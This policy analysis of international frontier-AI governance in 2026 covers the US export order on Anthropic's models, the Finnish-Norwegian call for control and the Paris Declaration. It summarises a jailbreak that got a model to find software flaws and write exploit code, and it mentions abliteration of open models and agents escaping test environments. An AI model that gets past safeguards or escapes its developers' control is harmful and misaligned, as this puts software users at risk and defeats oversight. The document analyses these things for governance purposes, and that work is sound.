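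One survey statement was that there would be robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies such as the UN. About 86% of respondents considered this desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought it likely or very likely.

In the second round, the experts rated how important different forums could be for global cooperation. Out of a possible 95 points, technical standards bodies such as ISO received 69 and international agreements received 68. Cooperation through the UN scored considerably lower because the experts doubted it could be effective or keep up with the technology. They also disagreed on whether international cooperation should focus on frontier models. One respondent called the safety debate "partly reductive" but thought it was the framework that could make cooperation possible.

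With 19 respondents, the one-point difference between standards and agreements is meaningless. The agreements category is also too broad to show what the experts had in mind, since it groups the Council of Europe's treaty with the OECD and the voluntary Hiroshima process. The experts answered in 2024, before the UN panel existed and before the American government turned against international oversight. The UN's low score is still worth taking seriously, because most of these experts had no commercial reason to oppose global rules and wanted them to succeed.

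### Small groups or universal membership

The main arguments for small groups are speed and trust. Countries with similar laws can agree on a test in months, and officials will share a confidential report with five governments that they would not send to all 193 UN members. A small group can also show that a rule works before asking others to adopt it.

In *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, a paper for the Dutch think tank Clingendael, Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026) make the related argument that the EU and its members should build "trusted AI partnerships" on two tracks. With technologically advanced countries, Europe would develop parts of the AI supply chain and a common position on governance. With countries such as Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil, it would offer training, help with auditing, and AI for farming or health care, so that these countries depend less on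 American and Chinese companies. Each EU country would contribute what it does best instead of competing with the others in every field.

This meets developing countries' demand for capacity better than a speech about safety does. Heijmans and colleagues recommend open models because users can adapt them and see how they work, but in their main proposals they do not dwell on the risk that users could also remove the safeguards from a model near the frontier. Openness therefore suits a crop-disease model better.

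The larger weakness of a small group is that it would not include the United States and China. If those two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, a coalition of the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Brazil would have at most the remaining 10%. Its members could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and some supply equipment that chip makers need. But they could not inspect American or Chinese models that never reached those markets.

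Universal membership at least brings both powers into the talks. It also gives a say to countries that will live with the effects of AGI without building it, and several experts in the Brookings discussion saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the rules. Broad agreement would also matter because a developer could otherwise move its riskiest work to a country outside the coalition. The EU made a similar point in May, when it warned of companies exploiting differences between jurisdictions, "especially with regards to systemic and universal risks".

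Other experts in that discussion found the Dialogue abstract and its future unclear. They doubted that the UN would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something narrow, such as how to respond when an openly released model causes an incident. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of existing institutions.

Parliament's two levels would combine the approaches, which seems the most sensible division of labour for frontier models. A small group could start exchanging test results and incident reports now, while the UN worked towards a few limits that every country could accept. But Parliament suggests building the global floor through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, all of which are non-binding. A floor that Chinese developers had to respect would need negotiations with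 Beijing, and the EU's strategy planned none on AI.

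## From lost access to a call for control, June to September 2026

Europe had formed partnerships and made statements at the UN on the assumption that Europeans could use the leading American models. In June 2026 the US government cut them off from two of those models for almost three weeks. The episode strengthened the case for European technology. It also made diplomats wonder whether other governments should have a say when one state decides that a model is too dangerous. By late September, Finland and Norway had persuaded about twenty countries to ask for an international institution that might give them a say in such decisions.

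### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend software against hackers.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, and under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The directive covered every foreign national, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both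 models off for everyone but kept its older models online.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. These results suggest that the order kept Europeans from an ability they could have got from a Chinese competitor.

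The government still had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards in Fable 5 kept the public from using that ability. An official who hears that someone has bypassed them once may not want to wait to find out whether the next attempt goes further.

On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). The company had also trained a new filter with the government's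 help. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless programming requests than before. European users got the stricter filter too, although no European authority had taken part in the talks that Anthropic describes.

Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

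European law offers little protection against such an order. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, but not make a developer keep supplying one. An American company would also have to obey its own government. Technical cooperation offers little protection either. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the directive made no exception for British nationals.

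### European worries and the G7 lunch at Évian

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) summed up the mood as a "wake-up call". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that the episode showed how Europe, Canada and others could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who was in Ireland that weekend on his way to the G7 summit, said the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify". He argued in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

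The Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty earlier that month, covering AI, chips, cloud services and open-source software. The American order therefore gave a new argument to people who already wanted less dependence, but it did not lower the cost of independence. Three months later, Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute still thought that the EU had changed its language more than its dependencies.

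The heads of the leading laboratories met the G7's leaders during the cut-off. On 17 June, the last day of the summit at Évian in France, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists six smaller companies also due to attend: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain.

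With these guests, every G7 country had at least one company at the lunch. That suited the host, President Emmanuel Macron, who has long campaigned for digital sovereignty and whose government has begun moving civil servants off Zoom and Microsoft Teams. It also suited Cohere, which had bought the German developer Aleph Alpha and hoped to sell "sovereign" AI to all seven governments. But the guest list mixed digital sovereignty with the control of frontier models. A company that makes video avatars or images can reduce Europe's dependence in its own field and still be irrelevant to controlling frontier models. The lunch had to cover both subjects on a day when the wars in Iran and Ukraine had already taken up most of the leaders' attention.

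### Pax Silica and the Dutch position

The EU also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply group for chips and minerals, in June, even though Europeans were worrying about American power that month. Europe's planned gigafactories need American chips, and the makers of those chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Membership should help Europeans get hardware, but the group's purpose does not extend to finished models, so it offers no assurance that the next model like Fable 5 will stay available.

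The Netherlands has gone further than most member states in developing its own AI diplomacy. Its prime minister called for a bloc of like-minded states in February, and the government followed with an international AI strategy in July. In September it backed the Finnish and Norwegian call and published the text itself. Dutch commitments to the bloc could conflict with those to Pax Silica, an American-led supply group. A group of middle powers gains influence by being able to refuse American requests, and export licences for ASML's machines, which the Dutch government issues, are among the few things such a group could withhold. Joining Pax Silica makes the Netherlands less likely to withhold them.

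### Von der Leyen's plan to "pace the frontier"

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned in her State of the Union address on 16 September that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She pointed to agents that had escaped from their test environments and inserted malicious code. She was also worried about models that improve themselves. She told Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and argued that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

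Her main proposal was to invite the leading laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Pacing the frontier roughly means keeping the most capable models from advancing faster than people's ability to control them. As "support" suggests, the companies would set the pace and public authorities would work out how to help. Stanciuc describes the plan the same way in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026).

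The Commission is unusually well placed to help AI laboratories make safety agreements, because it enforces European competition law. Article 101 TFEU prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they might be breaking that law. The article exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. The Commission could tell the laboratories in advance what sort of safety agreement it would accept, and what supervision it would require to stop them from using safety as a cover for fixing prices or shutting out smaller rivals.

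It is unclear whether the meeting has taken place. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, gives no date for it, though it gives a November date for new industrial AI projects. The 27 national leaders held their own first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, where the outside speakers were Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agenda that put competitiveness first and mentions no meeting with the American laboratories.

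Von der Leyen also promised to work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security. The AI Office already does some model evaluation. Early warning would be the most useful addition after June, if it meant partners told one another about a dangerous finding before acting on it. In the same speech, she offered Canada much closer ties, including a technology alliance and the status of first associate member of the EU.

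She also said that Europeans did not have to develop frontier technology themselves to "draw the greatest value from it". They could do so by using AI well in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. Soares and Jahangir point out in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026) that this was a considerable retreat from a year earlier, when she had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence".

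The claim is economically plausible, since most countries that gained from electricity did not invent the generator. But a company that rents Fable 5 by the month can lose access in an evening, while a factory keeps a generator it has bought. The claim holds only while foreign suppliers are able and willing to sell, and the June order had shown that this depends partly on the US government.

Soares and Jahangir interviewed critics who disliked different parts of the speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had loosened its digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but said the speech lacked red lines, independent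 evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. Uuk's last point is the most serious, because a company can leave a discussion about pacing whenever it likes and von der Leyen did not say what would happen then.

### What the Finnish and Norwegian call requests

Five days after the speech, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a somewhat more definite text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is less than a page long. Its signatories note that AI systems have recently evaded safety tests and broken into real systems, and they insist that AI must stay under human direction and control. They make three requests, each to a different audience.

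Companies are to develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.

Governments and regional organisations such as the EU are to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust.

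UN member states are to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is flawed because it is addressed to companies. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not commit to doing so in their own laws. This omission matters little for the EU, since the AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it matters more for a country like Kenya or Australia, whose leaders could have promised to require the testing they requested.

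The second request is the easiest to carry out. The Commission could negotiate confidentiality arrangements with other signatories, as Article 78 of the AI Act allows, and then send them incident reports. Canada and Singapore would be obvious candidates. This would not require a new institution or American consent, although the most important reports would concern American models, and developers might object to the Commission sharing them.

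The third is worded cautiously. It asks states only to "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods that others could use. This wording makes signing easier, but it leaves open nearly everything that negotiators would have to settle.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

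| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| EU institutions and members | European Commission, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European countries | Iceland, Moldova, Norway |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia, the Middle East and Turkey | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Others | Australia, Canada |

This group is wider than the EU's usual digital partners. South Africa and Kenya probably matter most for the call's prospects at the UN, where many governments suspect that safety rules will keep poorer countries from using AI. The signatories address that suspicion by saying they want more oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits.

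The day after the call was published, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not yet joined it, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). France joined later, and the call remains open to other leaders. Britain's absence was surprising because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Britain may have preferred not to endorse another group's text before trying to mediate, but this is only a guess.

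Only eight of the EU's 27 members were among the first signatories. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other 19, which include France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Of the ten founding members of the International Network of safety institutes, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU signed at the start. The five that did not included the United States and Britain, whose institutes have the most experience of testing unreleased models.

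Trump responded almost immediately, rejecting international control on 22 September. The UN Security Council took up AI the next day. Only the Council can bind every UN member state on matters of peace and security, and in principle it could order states to accept inspections. But any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could veto such an order, and none of them was among the call's first signatories. For now, supporters of an institution will have to build it through voluntary membership.

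### Standards and verification in the proposed institution

Setting standards has more existing work to build on than the institution's other proposed functions. The International Network has a guide to automated testing, the Code of Practice has deadlines for incident reports, and ISO can turn a method into a technical standard. A new body could choose among these and fill the gaps, especially in tests of agents.

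Companies are meanwhile writing standards of their own. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft uses four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
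- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first two by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique opened up only a narrow range of tasks. The US government evidently disagreed. Anthropic hopes that the framework and its work with the US government will offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". Governments outside the United States that want to influence the template will have to do so while the companies are still drafting it. An international institution that begins work in 2029 would probably inherit that template.

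Verification is harder, as the events of June showed. The government had the report and Anthropic had the models, but no European authority had a recognised right to both. A neutral body could have rerun the Amazon prompts on Fable 5, tried them on older models and told governments within days whether Fable 5 could do anything dangerous that the older models could not. It would have needed access to Fable 5 with and without its safeguards, a secure place to work and staff able to judge the answers.

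Anthropic has promised much of this, but to the US government. When a model significantly advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic is to give selected American agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers are to work alongside them. An international verifier would need a similar promise from each major developer, or a treaty like the one that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency access to nuclear plants. Neither the United States nor China has shown any interest in such a treaty. The institution could still begin by checking models whose developers agree and by studying open models, which requires no one's permission, but it would then have the least information about the models its members fear most.

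### Convening states without an agreed threshold

Bringing governments together in an emergency costs much less than inspecting data centres. It would also have addressed Europeans' lack of advance notice in June, when they learned of the order at about the same time as Anthropic's customers.

Suppose the institution had existed and the United States had been a member. Anthropic released the models on 9 June. When the US government learned of the Amazon report, it would have told the institution, which would have called its members to a secure meeting, perhaps by video. American officials would have explained their concern, Anthropic would have presented its tests, and Britain's institute would have reported what it found before the launch. The United States might still have issued its order on 12 June, because no government will give up the right to act on its own security. But Germany and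 France could have asked for an exemption for hospitals or power companies, or at least warned them to switch to another model. All this would have had to happen within three days, so members would have needed staff on call and a secure channel set up beforehand.

The strongest objection is that nobody has agreed how to measure the thresholds meant to trigger such a meeting. Each available measure has already failed in some way: training compute is only a proxy for ability, test scores vary with the tester's prompts, and companies can rewrite their own thresholds.

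Using jailbreaks as the trigger would be worse. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and argues that a jailbreak does little harm if it only unlocks requests within that margin. It also thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. If every successful jailbreak counted as a crossed threshold, the institution would have to meet constantly. Anthropic similarly warned that the government's standard, applied to all companies, would essentially halt new releases. It admits that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

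An AI institution could also let any member call a meeting by presenting its evidence, without waiting for a measured threshold to be crossed. Von der Leyen proposed a similar arrangement for the EU in her September speech, an Emergency Security Protocol modelled on Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Any member state could trigger it, and all of them would then have to meet and work out a common response. In an AI institution, some members would call meetings for political reasons, and a government that wanted to hide a dangerous model would not call one. Even so, holding some unnecessary meetings would be better than waiting until scientists agree on a number. Members could add measured thresholds for particular dangers later, once testers had methods that gave the same results in different countries.

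A request from a member would not help with unreleased models that only their developers know about. For these models, the institution would depend on whistleblowers, laws that require companies to report to their governments, and governments willing to pass the reports on.

### Can Europe slow what it does not build?

The day after von der Leyen's speech, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU can curtail AI. The leading laboratories train their models outside Europe and on other countries' chips, so Europe may have no way to make them slow down if they refuse. Nicole Lemke of the Berlin think tank interface accepts that Europe doesn't have to win the race to build the largest models, but warns that it needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware". She thinks expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate AI, builds on itself.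 A regulator that falls too far behind may therefore no longer understand the technology it regulates.

The June episode allows a comparison between the influence of a government that has the laboratories on its territory and that of the EU.

| | US government, from Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 | AI Office, from its powers since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary promises, made after an export order | The AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
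| Testing before release | Early access to models and safeguards, with help from company engineers | A report from companies that signed the Code; the Office's own powers before release are in dispute |
| News of misuse | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Resources | A significant allocation of Anthropic's computing power for testing and research | Its own small staff and outside contractors |

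The EU has a firmer legal basis than the United States. Anthropic complained that the American action lacked a transparent and fair process set down in law, and the AI Act comes closer to providing one. But within three weeks the US government obtained earlier access and more practical help from a single company, because it could stop that company's sales to foreigners with one letter.

Europe's market is its best-established source of influence. Developers want European customers, and the Commission can restrict a model that breaks the rules. This works well for getting developers to adopt safeguards and provide documents, but less well for controlling the speed of development, because a company could keep training a model in Texas for as long as it liked and bring it to Europe when it was ready. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European businesses would lose access as they did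 in June, this time by their own authorities' choice. Developers know this and may doubt that the Commission would do it for anything short of a disaster. The threat would be more credible if European companies had a good alternative ready.

Chip equipment affects training itself, so in principle it gives Europe more influence over the pace. Without ASML's machines, TSMC could not expand its production of the most advanced chips. But factories would keep the machines they already have, so a ban on new ones would take years to noticeably affect the number of chips. It would also hurt ASML, a Dutch company, first. The United States has leverage over ASML too, because the company's machines contain American parts, and it could retaliate by withholding chips or models. Threatening to withhold the machines is therefore close to useless against Washington except in an extreme crisis.

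They may be worth more as part of a bargain like the one the Centre for Future Generations has in mind, in which Europe would supply tracking hardware to the rival powers. ASML's position gives European officials a reason to join discussions between governments and chip makers about such devices. If the United States and China ever agree to limit large training runs, they will need equipment that neither fully controls, and Europe could be an acceptable supplier to both. But this influence remains potential until the two countries want such an agreement.

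*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* would instead use Europe's bargaining strength to secure guaranteed access to foreign models. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running after the June order, because Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it but could not. Europeans would therefore need a promise from the US government, perhaps to consult allies before restricting a model and to exempt essential services. Washington would want something in return, such as reliable deliveries of chip equipment or easier treatment of American companies under EU law. While bargaining for access, the Commission may find it harder to demand that the same companies slow down.

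A coalition could reduce that dependence by bringing in countries with other strengths. Canada has Cohere and announced a plan in June to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Britain, which von der Leyen named as a partner, has one of the two most experienced testing institutes. Germany and the Netherlands both signed the call and belong to Pax Silica. If such a group agreed on one set of tests and refused to buy models that had not passed them, a developer would risk losing far more than the European market. The call does not commit its signatories to any such agreement, and several might abandon one to get early access to a better model.

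Europe's influence also depends partly on what the developers want. It cannot force a slowdown on laboratories and governments that are determined to race. Von der Leyen argued that the laboratories have said they want to go more slowly, and in that case each one's main worry is that its rivals will not. A regulator with legal power over all companies that sell in a large market can reduce that worry by holding them to the same rules, even if it trains no models itself. Europe cannot do this for Chinese laboratories that ignore its market, or for a model that an American company uses only in-house. Only Washington and Beijing can give the laboratories the assurances they would need in those cases.

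## Commitments and proposals of October to December 2026

The Finnish and Norwegian call in September for testing, shared incident reports and an international institution left the details to others. Over the next ten weeks, governments, advisers and companies supplied a few of them. The EU and Canada agreed to share computing power, and nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. No text from these weeks creates a legal duty to test a frontier model or report on it, though parts of the Paris Declaration go further than European law.

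### What Canada and the EU agreed in Montréal

The leaders of Canada and the EU met in Montréal on 29 and 30 October and launched an Alliance for the Future. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) covers many subjects, including gas exports and the Arctic. In its passage on digital infrastructure, the two sides plan joint work on "the technologies and capabilities that underpin artificial intelligence", including cloud services, computing power, data and models.

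| Subject | What the two sides announced | Status at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Canada joins EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme | In effect |
| Digital trade | An agreement on data flows and online business | Main negotiations finished |
| Competition | Closer cooperation between competition authorities | Negotiations finished |
| AI infrastructure | Joint work on cloud, computing, data and models | Plan |
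| Standards | Bringing standards closer through CETA, their trade agreement | Aim |
| Research | Canadian participation in the next Horizon Europe programme | Talks to begin |

The firmest result for AI is that Canada joined EuroHPC, becoming the programme's 39th participating state on the day of the summit (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). The network has 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI factories (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, a very powerful supercomputer in Germany. Canada is also building a public AI supercomputer under an $890 million programme, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to connecting it to the European network.

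This will help universities and safety institutes that want to run open models or study how they work, but it won't produce a rival to the leading laboratories. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, while the Centre for Future Generations thought a competitive European laboratory would need about 200,000 of a newer type.

Canada and the EU agreed less on standards. The passage on CETA concerns industry in general. The Canada-EU Digital Partnership Council, a ministerial meeting held in December 2025, had been more specific about AI. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025) covers contacts between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the AI Office, an exchange on standards, and exploratory talks on accepting each other's product checks. As with South Korea, those checks would not cover frontier models.

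There is little to report on evaluation. In September, Commission president von der Leyen promised to work with Canada on model testing, verification and early warning. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026) lists supercomputing and AI infrastructure among the summit's results, but no programme for testing frontier models. The leaders planned an early-warning mechanism, but it covers threats to elections and public debate.

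The digital trade agreement may matter more than the paragraph on AI. In May the European Parliament asked that such agreements leave regulators enough technical access to enforce the AI Act. If the agreement with Canada protects source code without an exception for regulators, it could make the AI Office's work harder, at least with Canadian developers such as Cohere.

Canada's future status is also unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) refers to Canada becoming the EU's first "Associate Member". Smith (2026), in *Canada and EU announce ‘ever-closer association’ to bolster economic security*, notes that the joint statement avoids that phrase, which some EU countries dislike. The statement instead describes an "ever-closer association" short of full membership. The leaders have until June 2027 to define that association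 and could still include AI testing in it.

### The proposal to demand sight of unreleased models

The day before the summit began, Bello had suggested a more ambitious use for it, with Canada and the EU jointly demanding to know what unreleased models can do. The argument builds on the Finnish and Norwegian idea, by then backed by 29 countries and the Commission, that states should meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. States cannot do this unless they know that a model has crossed one, and companies often use their best models internally before anyone else sees them.

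Bello cites a September paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that systems able to automate AI research are "first used internally". A company could therefore greatly speed up its own progress without outsiders noticing. OpenAI published work from such a model on 6 October, when it released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that "an internal frontier model" had produced, but mathematicians could not examine the model itself.

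Governments given access to a model more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would also need harder tests to measure its abilities. In May, METR, an American testing organisation, estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could succeed half the time on software tasks that take human experts about 17 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

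The United States and China have both moved away from this kind of visibility. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. A joint European and Canadian demand would fill a gap, though it would go to companies whose own governments have chosen not to ask for this information.

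EU law provides a starting point, because developers may have to notify the Commission of a model above the training threshold well before they release it. But the notice contains little information about what the model can do, and a company that never intends to offer the model in Europe can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission. Canada has no comparable law, although McLauchlan reports that officials there are considering a regulatory body for AI.

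Canada would contribute its own safety institute and a strong research community but little market power, since it has fewer than a tenth as many people as the EU. The EU and Canada could begin by asking every developer that sells in either market whether it internally uses a model clearly more capable than its best public one, and what its tests of that model found. Developers could refuse, but governments could make an answer a condition of public contracts. The Brussels Times mentions no such demand among the summit's results.

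### The Paris Declaration's three commitments

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Many joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part. The meeting produced a political declaration that is not legally binding.

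The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories make three commitments, and how much each requires depends heavily on its verbs.

**A common framework for evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers are to establish one framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They single out the risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from growing autonomy, including loss of control. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results.

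The repository is the most concrete idea in the declaration. If two developers published their models' scores on hacking tests in the same format, a ministry in Nairobi or Riga could compare the models without testing them. The scores would mean little without the prompts used to get them, because three institutes once tested the same model and got results up to nine points apart. The declaration also names no host, budget or opening date. The transatlantic council promised a similar public repository of tests in 2022 but reported nothing on it in its final statement.

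**Responsibility and shutdown.** The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The effect of this commitment depends on whether a country has such standards. OpenAI must already obey the AI Act in Europe, so the commitment adds nothing there, and it requires nothing in a country without rules for frontier models.

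The developers make a more substantial promise about shutdown. They commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or stop a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". An agent that breaks into someone else's computers usually still runs on its developer's computers, so a working shutdown mechanism could end the intrusion once someone noticed it. It would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere, a model run from stolen weights, or an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The signatories also acknowledge the problem of "abliteration", editing an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but promise nothing specific about it.

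Governments, for their part, recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

**Incident reporting and early warning.** All signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed provisions are much weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of promptly sharing news of serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "precursor signals" of serious harm. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make one firmer promise, to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

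The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version of the declaration list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out. The discrepancy could be left over from an earlier draft. It changes little, because the word appears nowhere else in the full text and no clause explains who would verify what.

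### Who signed in Paris and who did not

The Dutch government's list, published the day after the meeting, has nine governments and nine companies:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom;
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Canadian version lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. It also lists four civil society supporters, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so the list may change again.

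Britain and Japan are the important additions, since neither was among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call. Britain coordinates the International Network of safety institutes, which the declaration mentions as a way to make test results more comparable. The companies that signed are largely those on the guest list of the G7 lunch at Évian in June, plus Microsoft and Hugging Face but without Google. Several of them make images, video avatars or business software, and their signatures matter little for the control of frontier models.

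Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. Only three of the EU's 27 members signed. Germany and the European Commission did not, although both had backed the September call.

The declaration does not explain these absences. The Commission plausibly had a legal reason. The September text urged others to act, whereas the signatories in Paris wrote "we commit". After the Court of Justice's ruling on the Swiss contribution, the Commission would have had good cause to seek the Council's approval before signing such a text. The phrase "competent national authorities" also fits the EU badly, because the EU's AI Office supervises frontier models there. Neither point applies to Germany, which has no obvious objection to the substance and may sign later.

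President Trump's rejection of international control of AI in September helps explain the American position, though Bessent's presence suggests that the US government wanted to hear the discussion. Google's absence is harder to explain, because it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, which ask more of it than the Paris text does. Meta had already refused to sign the Code.

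### The declaration compared with the Code of Practice

| Subject | Paris Declaration | EU law and the Code | Which goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers to assess | Hacking, weapons, autonomy and loss of control | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation | Code |
| Publication | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Full reports to the AI Office, mostly summaries for the public | Declaration |
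| Outside evaluation | Support "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice | A duty for signatories, with two exceptions | Code |
| Stopping a model | Mechanisms that cover training and internal use | Holding back or withdrawing a model whose risk is unacceptable | Declaration, before release |
| Open models | Acknowledgement that users can remove safeguards | The four duties of Article 55, if the model has systemic risk | EU law |
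| Liability | Recognition that the law should be clearer | Outside the Code | Declaration, as an aim |
| Incidents | "Timely" information, including precursor signals | First report within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | Code on deadlines, declaration on scope |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channels in every signatory country | A channel at the AI Office | Declaration, outside the EU |
| Enforcement | None | Fines and restrictions under the AI Act | EU law |

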